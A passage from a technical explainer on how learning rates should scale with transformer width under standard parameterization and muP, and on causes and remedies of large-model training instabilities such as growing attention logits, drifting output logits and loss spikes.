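The sum starts with a typical size of about 1, so a shift of 0.13 changes it slightly, while a shift of 2.0 is about twice that size. Keeping the aligned shift at 0.13 requires a learning rate 16 times lower at width 2,048 than at width 128. Keeping the unaligned shift constant requires a rate only 4 times lower. The correct rule therefore depends on how much alignment develops in training, which Everett and colleagues measured to be between the two extremes.

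These calculations give an upper limit on stable learning rates rather than the best rate. The two usually fall together as width grows, because the loss rises slowly below the best rate and steeply above it, so the best rate tends to be close to the limit. But the exponents don't predict the best rate precisely. In Lingle's SP grid, the best rate fell by a factor of 64 between widths 128 and 2,048, while a 1/n rule would predict a factor of 16.

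Adafactor, another optimizer, multiplies the normalized gradient by the typical size of the weights it is updating. Hidden weights have a size of about 1/√n, so each one moves by η/√n and an aligned update shifts the unit's sum by η√n. This shift is 4 times larger at width 2,048 than at width 128, compared with 16 times larger with Adam. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this may partly explain why the T5 language models, trained with Adafactor, could use one set of hyperparameters from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, unlike the GPT-3 models, trained with Adam.

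### New weights and new inputs

So far the incoming activations have stayed the same, but in practice all layers train at once. A layer's output h = Wx changes because its own weights change by ΔW and because earlier layers change its input by Δx:

Δh = ΔW·x + W·Δx + ΔW·Δx

If a weight goes from 2 to 2.1 while its input goes from 3 to 3.2, their product rises from 6 to 6.72. The change in the weight contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, the change in the input contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the two changes multiplied together contribute 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Haas and colleagues call the sum of the first and third parts the "effective" update, which comes from the change in the layer's own weights, and the second part the "propagating" update.

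The layer's own learning rate controls the effective update, which grows with width as calculated above. That rate doesn't affect the propagating update, which contains the initial weights W. In a hidden layer, the propagating update is usually harmless because its size stays about the same at every width. If each input changes by about 1, a random matrix with entries of size 1/√n changes each output by about 1.

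The output layer may be an exception. The gradients that train the earlier layers pass backwards through the output weights, so the changes in the last hidden activations may align with those weights. In the two-layer example the alignment is perfect, because the hidden activations change by θV. This is harmless only because each activation changes by about θ/√n. If we raised the input layer's learning rate by a factor of √n, each hidden activation would change by about θ, and the propagating update would be θ√n(V·V), or about θ√n. With θ = 0.01, this is 0.11 at width 128 and 0.45 at width 2,048.

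The theories differ in how much of this alignment they assume. The original derivation of μP assumes that it is complete. Under that assumption, no choice of learning rates lets SP achieve feature learning (changes in the hidden activations that do not vanish as width grows) while keeping the output bounded, so the initial output weights have to be smaller. Everett and colleagues assume that this particular alignment stays small, in which case SP can achieve both with per-layer learning rates. Kalra and Barkeshli take the success of those rates as evidence that complete alignment may be too strong an assumption.

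### One learning rate, three kinds of layer

Everett and colleagues work out how the highest stable learning rate for each type of layer should change with width n under SP. These are their results when updates are fully aligned with the activations:

| Layer | SGD | Adam | Adafactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | √n | constant | constant |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n |

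The embedding layer differs from the others because it is a lookup table. Each token's embedding is one vector from the table, and each entry of that vector is a single weight, so computing an entry involves no sum over the width. Adam changes each entry by about η per step, regardless of the network's width.

With SGD, gradients in the embedding and hidden layers also shrink as the network widens, because they pass through output weights of size 1/√n. The embedding layer's learning rate has to grow like √n to compensate. In a hidden layer, the aligned sum multiplies the effect of an update by n, but the smaller gradient divides it by √n. The effect therefore grows like √n, and the rate has to fall like 1/√n. The output layer's gradient doesn't shrink with width, so its rate has to fall like 1/n.

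Going from width 128 to 2,048 under SGD, the embedding rate should therefore rise by a factor of 4, while the hidden rate should fall by a factor of 4 and the output rate by a factor of 16. A single rate cannot do all three. If it falls by a factor of 4, each step changes the output 4 times as much as at width 128. If it falls by a factor of 16, the output is stable, but the hidden rate is 4 times too low and the embedding rate 64 times too low. In the standard theory, as Haas and colleagues summarize it, outputs under SP grow without limit if the rate falls more slowly than 1/n, and feature learning vanishes if it falls like 1/n. In practice SP works better than this suggests, partly because cross-entropy loss tolerates growing outputs.

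Adam reduces the conflict, since the hidden and output layers need the same exponent and only the embedding layer differs. (The normalization gains also don't involve a sum over the width, because each one multiplies a single activation.) *Tensor Programs V* found that over the first four Adam steps in SP transformers, the output logits changed more in wider models, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. Lowering the global learning rate to limit the change in the logits therefore also slows the embeddings.

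The attention logits also changed more in wider models. Each logit is usually the dot product of a query and a key, each with d entries, divided by √d. This scaling suits independent vectors, whose dot product grows like √d. During training, however, queries and keys become correlated, and their dot product can grow like d. With entries of size 1 and perfect alignment, the scaled logit would be 8 for d = 64 and 16 for d = 256. Many model families avoid this source of growth by adding attention heads and keeping d the same.

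Kalra and Barkeshli tested how much a low learning rate in the embedding layer matters. They trained transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, and retuned the learning rate at every width. Under their version of SP, which uses a rate of η/n in all layers, training was unstable near the best rate and the final losses were erratic. The instabilities disappeared when they removed the division by n for the embedding layer alone, and similar ones appeared when they added it to the embedding layer of μP models. Each configuration ran with only one random seed, but chance is an unlikely explanation because changing the same setting in opposite directions had opposite effects.

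Kalra and Barkeshli also changed the embedding learning rate partway through training. Lowering it in a μP model raised the final loss by about 0.1 to 0.2, with a larger increase the earlier they lowered it. Raising it early in an SP model removed the instabilities and improved the result. The sum argument explains why a low rate delays the embeddings, but not why slow embeddings make the rest of the network unstable, an effect they find counterintuitive.

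The constant embedding rate in the table may also need correction. It comes from a theory in which width grows while the vocabulary stays the same size, but language models usually have far more tokens than units in a layer. Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, analyzed one step of a simplified Adam on a linear model with only an embedding and an output layer. For a large vocabulary, they found that the ratio of the embedding rate to the hidden rate should grow like √n, not n. They also trained transformers with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and widths from 256 to 4,096, searching over separate rates for each type of layer. The best embedding rate fell as width increased, though more slowly than 1/n. On this account, the ideal embedding and hidden rates move apart by a factor of 4 between widths 128 and 2,048, instead of 16, so using a single rate for both is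 still a compromise but does less harm.

### Why small models may give no warning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) writes the learning rate as η₀·n^c, where n is the width, η₀ does not depend on width and c is the scaling exponent. A search at one width finds only the product of η₀ and n^c, so it cannot show whether c is wrong. Everett and colleagues warn that a wrong exponent can go unnoticed in small models.

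Even testing several widths may not reveal that a learning rate will fail at larger ones. Suppose training tolerates a shift of up to 1 in a hidden unit's sum, and Adam runs at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. With aligned updates, the shifts at widths 128, 256 and 512 are 0.13, 0.26 and 0.51, so all three models train well and the wider ones probably reach lower loss. The shift passes 1 at a width of 1,000. If only a tenth of each update were aligned, the threshold would be near 10,000, well beyond the widths most researchers use for tuning.

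*Tensor Programs V* shows this happening. At a low fixed learning rate, wider SP models had lower training loss throughout training, but this pattern failed at width 2,048. At a high fixed rate, loss could get worse with each increase in width. Both results combine five random seeds. The sudden drop in the best rate beyond width 512 in Lingle's grid is consistent with this, although the grid cannot show which layer caused it.

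Tuning one hyperparameter can also hide the bad scaling of another. In a toy model based on one in *Tensor Programs V*, the result depends on (a + b)√n, where n is the width, a and b are hyperparameters, and the best value of the expression is 1. If an engineer fixes b at 0.05 and tunes only a, the best a at width 128 is 0.038, and the problem is hidden. At width 2,048, the best a is −0.028, because b alone already pushes the expression above 1. If a had to be positive, as a learning rate does, no value of a would reach the optimum.

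Fits across several model sizes give a rough check on the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) took the five best learning rates at each size and fitted a power law in the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For AdamW in one family of transformers, the fitted exponent was −0.52. At constant depth, parameters grow like n², so this would correspond to about n^−1.04, close to the 1/n rule for hidden layers. The exponent was about −0.42 for the optimizer Muon and −0.62 for ADANA, the paper's own optimizer. In a second family, models below 100 million parameters did not follow a power law and were excluded from the fit, so extrapolating from those small models alone would have been unreliable.

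### What Hayou proved

The argument from sums is a heuristic. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Soufiane Hayou proves a version of it for linear networks of the form

f(x) = V·(W_L ⋯ W₁W₀x)

Training updates only the L hidden matrices W₁ to W_L, using gradient descent on the whole dataset with squared error. The first matrix W₀ and the output weights V keep their random initial values. In this setting, the only difference between SP and μP is the variance of V, which is 1/n under SP and 1/n² under μP. The learning rate η has no width factor in either case.

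After one step, each trained matrix is its initial value plus η times a fixed matrix. Multiplying the matrices together makes the output a polynomial in η. Under μP, the coefficients of η², η³ and higher powers vanish as the network widens, while the coefficient of η approaches a constant. The loss is then nearly a parabola in η, and the best rate approaches

η* = (m/L) · (yᵀKy)/‖Ky‖²

Here m is the number of training examples, y is the vector of their targets, and K contains the dot products of their inputs divided by the input dimension. The formula does not include the width, so the best rate for a sufficiently wide network also works for a wider one. The remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Deeper networks need lower rates because of how the formula depends on L.

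Under SP, the larger output weights make the coefficients grow with width, and Hayou proves that the best learning rate for one step converges to zero. In simulations, this rate fell roughly as 1/n, as in the two-layer example.

The μP result extends to any fixed number of steps. From the second step on, the higher powers of η no longer vanish, so there is no simple formula for the best rate. It still converges to a positive constant as width grows, provided that the loss of the infinitely wide network has a single minimum. The SP result is proved only for the first step, although in simulations with 5 and 10 steps the best rate continues to fall with width.

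The theorems do not cover several features of real training. The networks are linear, and the loss is not cross-entropy. Hayou tested Adam and nonlinear networks only in small experiments, where the best rate under μP was again stable. The first and last layers are not trained, so the proof also does not address the conflict between embedding, hidden and output layers. The width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, whereas language models usually train for many more steps than they have units in a layer.

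*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) relaxes the last restriction for a network with one trainable matrix. Under some conditions on the data, tuning the learning rate on a narrower μP network still works well if the number of steps grows more slowly than √n. In ordinary practice, with a constant batch size and a constant number of tokens per parameter, the number of steps grows much faster, like n².

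They also show that a stable best learning rate is not enough to make transferring it from a narrow network to a wider one worthwhile. They compare the extra loss from using a narrow network's best rate in an infinitely wide one with the difference between the two networks' best losses. The first usually becomes negligible relative to the second as the narrow network gets wider, but they construct a dataset for which both shrink at the same pace even though the best rate converges.

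## Why does standard parameterization work better than theory predicts?

Standard parameterization (SP) works better than theory predicts largely because training with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, can stay stable even when the logits grow with width. In the older theory, any such growth is a failure. Learning rates low enough to prevent it are too low for the hidden layers of a very wide network to learn much. Cross-entropy allows higher rates, at which the hidden layers still learn. Haas and colleagues derive this for perceptrons trained with SGD. For transformers trained with Adam, the evidence is experimental, and the optimizer and the normalization layers also seem to help.

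### The puzzle

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) predicted that SP's logits stay bounded only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, and that feature learning then vanishes. At a rate proportional to 1/n, each hidden activation changes by only about 1/√n. An infinitely wide network then behaves like a linear model on fixed random features, which is called the kernel regime. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) had already noted that the learning rates from infinite-width theory do not closely match the ones used in practice.

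In practice, the best learning rate often falls more like 1/√n as width n grows. Between widths 256 and 4,096, it would then fall by a factor of 4, compared with 16 under 1/n. Haas and colleagues fitted a power law to the published learning rates and widths of the GPT-3 models and found an exponent of −0.648, although batch size and depth also changed across that family. But in Lingle's grid, the best rate fell faster than 1/n.

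One common explanation is that real networks have finite width. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that SP networks may learn features because of their finite width and because people train them with larger steps than the theory allows. But this does not explain why the larger steps are safe. Haas and colleagues found the largest gap between theory and practice in two-layer perceptrons trained for a single pass through the data, so great depth and long training cannot be the main causes. They then tested two more specific explanations, the catapult effect and weak alignment, before turning to the loss function.

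### Early instability that corrects itself

Training sometimes recovers from a learning rate that is slightly too high. The loss rises for a few steps while the network moves to a less sharply curved region of the loss surface, where the same learning rate is stable. Researchers call this the catapult effect.

The two-layer linear network from the previous section shows how far it can help. Its output for the input 1 is f = V·U. Suppose the target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature is then roughly S = U·U + V·V, which is about n + 1 at initialization, and one SGD step gives

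f′ = f(1 − ηS + η²f²) and S′ = S + ηf²(ηS − 4)

While f is small, the error shrinks if the learning rate η is below 2/S. Between 2/S and 4/S, the error grows at first, but S falls until η is low enough for training to settle. Above 4/S, the error and S both grow and training diverges. The catapult effect doubles the usable learning rate, from 0.0155 to 0.031 at width n = 128 and from 0.00098 to 0.00195 at n = 2,048, but the higher limit still falls as 1/n. Haas and colleagues reached the same conclusion for other targets and confirmed it in simulations. The result covers only a linear network with squared error, so nonlinear networks could still recover in other ways.

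### Weak alignment

Weak alignment between updates and activations would solve the puzzle neatly, because the highest stable rate for Adam would then fall like 1/√n. Everett and colleagues found some support for this idea in transformers. For a layer with weights W and incoming activations x, they measured

A = log_n( ‖Wx‖ / (‖W‖·‖x‖) )

where each norm is the root-mean-square size of the entries. A is 0.5 if the weights and activations are independent and 1 if they are fully aligned. In SP models with 1.9 billion parameters, trained with Adam, A peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 in the output layer and did not exceed 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. Everett and colleagues concluded that the earlier theory may be too cautious.

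Haas and colleagues object that W contains the initial weights as well as the updates. At width 4,096, initial weights have a typical size of 1/64, while a fully aligned update needs entries of only 1/4,096 to shift a unit's sum by 1. The initial weights also contribute about 1 to the sum, so the total is about 1.4. The formula then gives A = 0.54 for W, which looks like almost no alignment, even though it gives 1 for the update alone.

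Everett and colleagues recognized this effect and used it to explain why SP showed less alignment than μP. They chose the combined measure because the separate contributions can partly cancel, and their total determines how large the activations become. That is a good reason to use it for checking whether activations are growing, but the alignment of a layer's updates is more relevant for deciding how its learning rate should change with width.

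Haas and colleagues therefore measured the updates separately. They also replaced the root-mean-square size of the update matrix with its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, because updates that accumulate in many directions distort the root-mean-square measure. In SP transformers trained with AdamW, alignment weakened during training but hardly depended on width. On the first step, alignment scaled as width to the power −0.08 in both a feed-forward layer and the output layer, which means a 20% loss over a 16-fold increase in width. The weak-alignment explanation would require an exponent of −0.5, or a 75% loss. After about 2,000 batches, the exponents were still much closer to 0 than to −0.5.

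The operator norm also has a drawback. Adam's learning rate controls the size of an update's individual entries, and entries of the same size stretch a vector less if the update spreads over many directions. So alignment by this measure could stay constant as the width n grows, even if the effect of a given learning rate grew more slowly than n. However, Haas and colleagues also tracked the updates' effects directly over the first 700 batches. With a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the effects in the hidden and output layers were about the same at every width, as strong alignment predicts.

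Learning-rate sweeps by Everett and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they set each layer's rate assuming no alignment, the hidden rate scaled as 1/√n with width n, but the best overall multiplier also fell, as n^−0.58 to n^−0.69, in three parameterizations, including SP. The best hidden rate therefore fell slightly faster than 1/n. When they assumed full alignment, the best multiplier under SP barely changed with width.

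*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that strong alignment lasts. Each update averages the gradients of B examples. An example's own gradient aligns fully with its activations, while each unrelated gradient interferes with a relative strength of 1/√n, where n is the width. Together, the unrelated gradients add up to about √(B/n), which is negligible when the batch is much smaller than the width. Otherwise, alignment depends on width. Haas and colleagues trained transformers on batches of 131,072 tokens. If each token counts as an example, the interference at width 4,096 is 5.7 times as large as the example's own contribution. Real gradients are correlated, especially early in training, which keeps alignment higher than this estimate suggests. The paper finds that μP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training.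 Strong alignment is therefore well supported early in a run, when the learning rate reaches its peak, but not later.

The two groups also disagree about the output layer. Everett and colleagues assume that its initial weights stay nearly unaligned with changes in the last hidden activations, while Haas and colleagues measured strong alignment. Vocabulary size may explain why this alignment does little harm in language models. The initial output matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of about 1 + √(n/d), where n is the width and d is the number of possible outputs. As width grows from 256 to 4,096, this factor rises only from 1.09 to 1.36 with 32,000 tokens, but from 6 to 21 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

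This would explain why the two groups' results conflict. Everett and colleagues combined the standard initialization with per-layer learning rates and found that the best base learning rate stayed the same across widths in language models. Haas and colleagues found that it fell as width increased in single-pass training on images.

### Why cross-entropy tolerates growing logits

The alignment measurements imply that logits grow with width at the learning rates people use, at least once the network is wide enough. Whether this ruins training depends on the loss function. For squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit f is f − y, where y is the target. For cross-entropy, it is p − y, where p is the softmax probability and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

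Suppose one step pushes the correct class's logit to 500 while the others stay near 0. Under squared error with a target of 1, the derivative with respect to that logit is 499, so the next update is very large and may overshoot further. Under cross-entropy, the predicted probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, so the derivative is almost 0. If the step had favored a wrong class, the cross-entropy derivatives would be almost exactly −1 for the correct class and +1 for the wrong one. Their magnitude can never exceed 1, however far the logits have moved.

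Limiting the output to probabilities is not enough by itself. With squared error after a softmax, the derivative contains an extra factor that vanishes as one probability approaches 1, so the network stops learning even from confident mistakes. Cross-entropy cancels this factor.

Haas and colleagues worked out what happens to a perceptron with at least two hidden layers when SGD uses a learning rate proportional to n^−α:

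| Exponent α | Logits | Hidden activations | Outcome with cross-entropy | Outcome with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | bounded | change by 1/√n or less | stable | stable |
| from 1/2 up to 1 | grow like n^(1−α) | change by about n^(1/2−α) | controlled divergence | collapse |
| below 1/2 | grow without limit | grow without limit | collapse | collapse |

The exponents follow from the sums in the previous section. Each output weight changes by about n^−α, and n aligned changes add up to n^(1−α). In a hidden layer, the gradient first passes through output weights of size 1/√n, which reduces the sum to n^(1/2−α). The input layer has no sum over the width, so its activations change by only n^(−1/2−α).

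At α = 1/2, the hidden layers learn at the same pace at every width. If the width rises from 256 to 16,384, the logits grow by a factor of 8 and the changes made by the input layer shrink by a factor of 64. At α = 1, the same increase in width leaves the size of the logits unchanged, but the changes in the hidden layers shrink by a factor of 8 and those in the input layer by a factor of 512.

Below α = 1/2, updates to the output weights outgrow the initial weights. This enlarges the gradients reaching the hidden layers, which enlarges the activations and then the gradients again. Haas and colleagues support this part with a heuristic argument and prove the rest. Their proof assumes that the number of steps and the batch size stay constant as the width grows. It also does not guarantee a low loss, since "controlled" refers to the activations and gradients. For example, a wrong prediction with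 a logit gap of 50 has a loss of about 50.

### Experiments with perceptrons

Haas and colleagues trained perceptrons up to width 16,384 for one pass through MNIST (images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. They used the same data for all widths and retuned the learning rate at each one. In eight-layer networks of width n trained with SGD, the highest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n with cross-entropy and 1/n with squared error, as predicted. The best learning rate was often close to the highest stable one.

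Haas and colleagues found that, with squared error under SP, neither training nor test loss improved steadily with width. Retuning a single learning rate does not make larger networks reliably better here, because every stable rate is too low for the hidden layers. The choice of loss mattered much less under μP, which keeps the hidden layers learning. In the final version of the experiments, squared error did better than cross-entropy under μP.

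Shallow networks followed the theory less closely. In three-layer perceptrons on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate stayed roughly constant over many widths and began to fall only at a width of 16,384. Haas and colleagues observed that more hidden units became inactive in these networks, which limited the growth of activations. Networks with eight or more layers did not show this effect, and their highest stable learning rate fell as 1/√n. Finite width therefore explains some results, but mainly in networks much shallower than those in common use.

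### Transformers, Adam and normalization

The transformers had six layers and widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, which gave them 30 million, 167 million and 1.4 billion parameters respectively. Each trained on about 1.4 billion tokens, again with a retuned learning rate. With SGD, the best learning rate and the highest stable one both fell roughly as 1/√n.

With AdamW, the best learning rate fell roughly like 1/√n when the normalization layers had trainable parameters, such as gains. When Haas and colleagues froze these parameters, it fell more nearly like 1/n. These exponents are approximate because they ran each AdamW configuration with only one random seed. All these models also normalized the queries and keys in attention. Without that step, the highest stable learning rate fell faster than 1/n, even with a longer warmup.

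Haas and colleagues suggest that the gains, like the embeddings, need a learning rate that does not fall as width n grows, and so raise the best single rate. Their experiment with three-layer perceptrons, trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, supports this. The best rate fell like 1/√n, but like 1/n when they froze the input layer. Their suggestion explains why a higher rate is useful, but not why the transformers remained stable at that rate.

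Adam probably accounts for part of that stability. It cancels the scale of the gradient, so large activations do not lead to ever larger updates as they do with SGD. Two- and three-layer perceptrons trained with Adam could use learning rates that fell like 1/√n even with squared error, so cross-entropy cannot fully explain the stability under Adam. Haas and colleagues also sketch a version of their theory for Adam, in which hidden activations stay bounded only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. This version does not cover the slower decline in transformers with trainable gains.

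### What still changes with width

Even when the hidden layers learn well, the input layer learns less as an SP network widens. Haas and colleagues showed this with synthetic data that had 100 input dimensions, only two of which determined the label. Under SP, wider three-layer perceptrons generalized worse because their input layers no longer learned to pick out the two useful dimensions. Two-layer networks with cross-entropy avoided the problem because they have no matrix between hidden layers and can use a learning rate that stays constant as they widen. In the transformers, the updates to the embeddings and gains shrank as 1/n when the learning rate did.

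Growing logits may also make a network overconfident, and very large values can exceed the range of the number format. Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth may be one reason developers penalize output logits.

Networks that perform well at today's widths may still behave differently at larger ones. In three-layer perceptrons trained with SGD at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, the effects of updates to the input and hidden layers grew more slowly with width than predicted, by a factor of √n, where n is the width. The gradients for these layers pass through the output weights, whose random initial values were much larger than their accumulated updates even at width 16,384. When Haas and colleagues set the initial output weights to zero, the predicted growth appeared at small widths.

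The faster-growing part must eventually dominate in ordinary networks as well. If it is 400 times smaller than the other part at width 256, and its relative size grows with the square root of width, the two become equal at a width of about 41 million. Haas and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements that the change would occur at a width near 40 million, more than 3,000 times that of the largest GPT-3 model. They could not test this, and the trend up to a width of 16,384 would not reveal it.

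Other changes may appear at much smaller widths. In three-layer perceptrons trained with Adam, the predicted growth of the activations began only at a width of about 8,192. In language models, the output layer should behave differently once the width approaches the size of the vocabulary. Everett and colleagues caution that if their learning-rate rules slightly undercorrect for alignment, activations or logits could grow so slowly with width that their widest models, at 16,384, are unharmed but wider ones become unstable.

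## What goes wrong inside a large transformer when training becomes unstable?

Training becomes unstable when numbers inside the network grow too large, or shrink too far, for the settings in use. In transformers, attention logits can grow until each token attends to a single other token, and output logits can drift far from zero. The loss surface can curve too sharply for the step size. Gradients can also become so small that Adam's constant ε outweighs them. (An embedding layer that learns too slowly is a further source of trouble, as Kalra and Barkeshli found.)

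| Failure | Visible sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attention logits | The largest attention logit climbs into the thousands | Query-key normalization |
| Drifting output logits | Logits become very negative, and the loss rises late in training | z-loss |
| Curvature too high for the step | Sudden loss spikes | Longer warmup or a lower peak rate |
| Gradients smaller than ε | Weights barely move at an unchanged learning rate | Smaller ε |

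### Large-model failures in small models

By 2023, several teams had reported failures in large transformers that did not occur in smaller ones with the same settings. Repeating such runs is very expensive, but Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023) reproduced two of the failures in small models by training them at very high learning rates.

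Most of their models had between a few million and 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Width, depth and the number of attention heads grew together. Every size trained for 100,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The highest is 500 times the rate OpenAI used for its smallest GPT-3 model.

They summarized each sweep with a measure called learning rate sensitivity:

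sensitivity = average over η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*]

L(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, L* is the lowest loss in the sweep, and L₀ is the loss before training, which limits how much a failed run can raise the sensitivity. A sensitivity of zero means every learning rate gives the same final loss. For all eleven rates in Lingle's grid, the formula gives about 0.17 at width 128, 0.52 at width 512 and 1.81 at width 2,048.

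Wortsman and colleagues also found that sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, even in models that had the standard remedies. A poorly chosen learning rate therefore harms a larger model more, on average. Adding layers raised sensitivity faster than adding width. Sensitivity changed little when they halved or doubled the number of training steps, or when they made the batch up to four times larger while keeping the total data the same.

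In tests, a simple version of μP kept the best learning rate nearly constant as width grew, but it did not reduce sensitivity to the learning rate or improve the loss. A correct scaling rule can help engineers find the best rate, but it may not keep training stable at a much higher one.

These experiments concern slow divergence, in which the loss rises and does not come back down. They do not reproduce the fast spikes that also occur in large runs.

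### Attention logits that grow

An attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key, each with d entries, divided by √d. A softmax turns a token's logits into weights that add up to 1. If a token's logits for two other tokens are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the queries and keys both triple in size, the logits become 18 and 0, and the second weight falls to about 0.00000002. The derivatives of the weights with respect to the logits shrink to about the same size, so the gradient can barely correct an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token.

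A team at Google encountered growing attention logits while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in much smaller models at high learning rates. In the theory behind μP, attention logits grow because queries and keys become correlated during training. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, however, the queries and keys grew longer without pointing in more similar directions. They suggest that attention fails first because its logits depend on the product of two weight matrices. Doubling both matrices quadruples the logits, whereas doubling the one matrix in an ordinary layer only doubles its output.

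Concentrated attention may not fully explain the instability. The instability persisted when the researchers replaced the softmax with a function that does not require attention weights to sum to a fixed total.

Query-key normalization (QK-norm) rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. If the entries of each vector have a root-mean-square size of 1, a vector with d entries has length √d. The attention logit, which is the dot product of a query and a key divided by √d, therefore cannot exceed √d, or about 11 for d = 128. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but with it a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

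The team also used logit growth to predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps, and every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. At each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to these logits across model sizes. From the curve for a rate of 0.01, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000. They trained that model without QK-norm, and it diverged with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

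A separate test forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss worsened when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. This supports the threshold, although the forecast succeeded in only one case.

Later work supports the use of QK-norm, but most versions multiply the normalized vectors by trainable gains, which can grow and let the logits become large again. If both gains triple, the limit on the logits rises ninefold. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, the gains kept growing until the gradients rose too, so the developers removed the gains. In a 400-million-parameter model from *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest logit grew but leveled off without intervention.

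The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that used the normalization from Olmo 3, which rescales all the heads in a layer together. When the model was trained with the Muon optimizer, a few heads still grew and dominated the logits. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

QK-norm may also discard useful information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues that the size of a query controls how sharply a token focuses its attention, while the size of a key controls how much attention a token attracts. The paper's alternative limits growth but keeps some of this information, and it reached lower loss than both QK-norm and ordinary attention in models from 190 million to 7 billion parameters. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) gives the query and key weights their own learning rates instead of modifying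 the vectors, with results competitive with QK-norm.

### Output logits that drift

The output softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss does not keep their average near zero. Wortsman and colleagues saw output logits become very negative towards the end of training, followed by divergence. Without weight decay, this happened in models of every size.

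The developers of PaLM, a large Google language model, had introduced the usual remedy. It is called z-loss and adds a small penalty to the training loss:

10⁻⁴ · (log Z)²

The penalty keeps the logits from drifting by holding log Z near zero, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In the 2023 experiments, the penalty resolved the divergence at every model size.

Later research traced the drift to Adam. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.9 for the correct token and 0.6 and 0.3 for the others. These sum to zero, as they always do with cross-entropy, so a step of SGD leaves the average logit unchanged. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the derivatives, so the correct token's logit rises by some amount, the other two each fall by that amount, and the average falls. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg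 (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, argue that z-loss only treats the symptoms of this drift. They keep the output weights centered on zero, for example by subtracting their average across the vocabulary after every step, and this made training more stable than z-loss did.

A shift shared by all the logits would not affect the predictions if the arithmetic were exact, but Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, attribute the damage to rounding. Most large models compute with bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. Two logits of −0.4 and −1.3 keep their difference of 0.9 almost exactly. If both drift down by 300, they become −300.4 and −301.3, which bfloat16 rounds to −300 and −302. The difference is now 2, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities from 2.5 to 7.4.

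To test this, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1 for about 570 tokens per parameter. Runs that used bfloat16 both to store the output layer's weights and to do its calculations failed first, and runs that used it only for the calculations failed later. With 32-bit precision in the output layer, all five runs stayed stable, although their logits grew too. Z-loss, centering and switching the output layer from AdamW to SGD with momentum all prevented the failures and kept rounding errors small.

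In models with 404 million parameters, a run could appear stable for most of training before its loss began to rise permanently. According to the paper, results from small models at such high learning rates may not carry over to ordinary large runs.

Training can become unstable even without a high learning rate. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and then lowered its learning rate from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ towards 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The training loss slowly rose. Neither resetting the optimizer nor removing weight decay helped. The team then found that the output layer's weights were growing out of control, and z-loss fixed the problem.

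### Curvature, warmup and loss spikes

As in the two-layer linear network, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss. With λ = 10, a step at a rate of 0.15 overshoots the lowest point but ends closer to it, while every step at 0.25 ends farther away.

In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. When the learning rate is well below the stability limit, curvature often rises until that limit is reached, and training then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a curvature measure that needs fewer than ten forward passes, which makes it practical to track this behavior in large language models.

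The start of pretraining is especially risky. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that language models begin in sharply curved regions of the loss landscape and move to flatter ones. If warmup is too short, the learning rate rises before the curvature has fallen, and the loss spikes or stalls. For peak rates from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the rate. At 2⁻⁷ it was 1,024 steps, the same as at 2⁻⁸.

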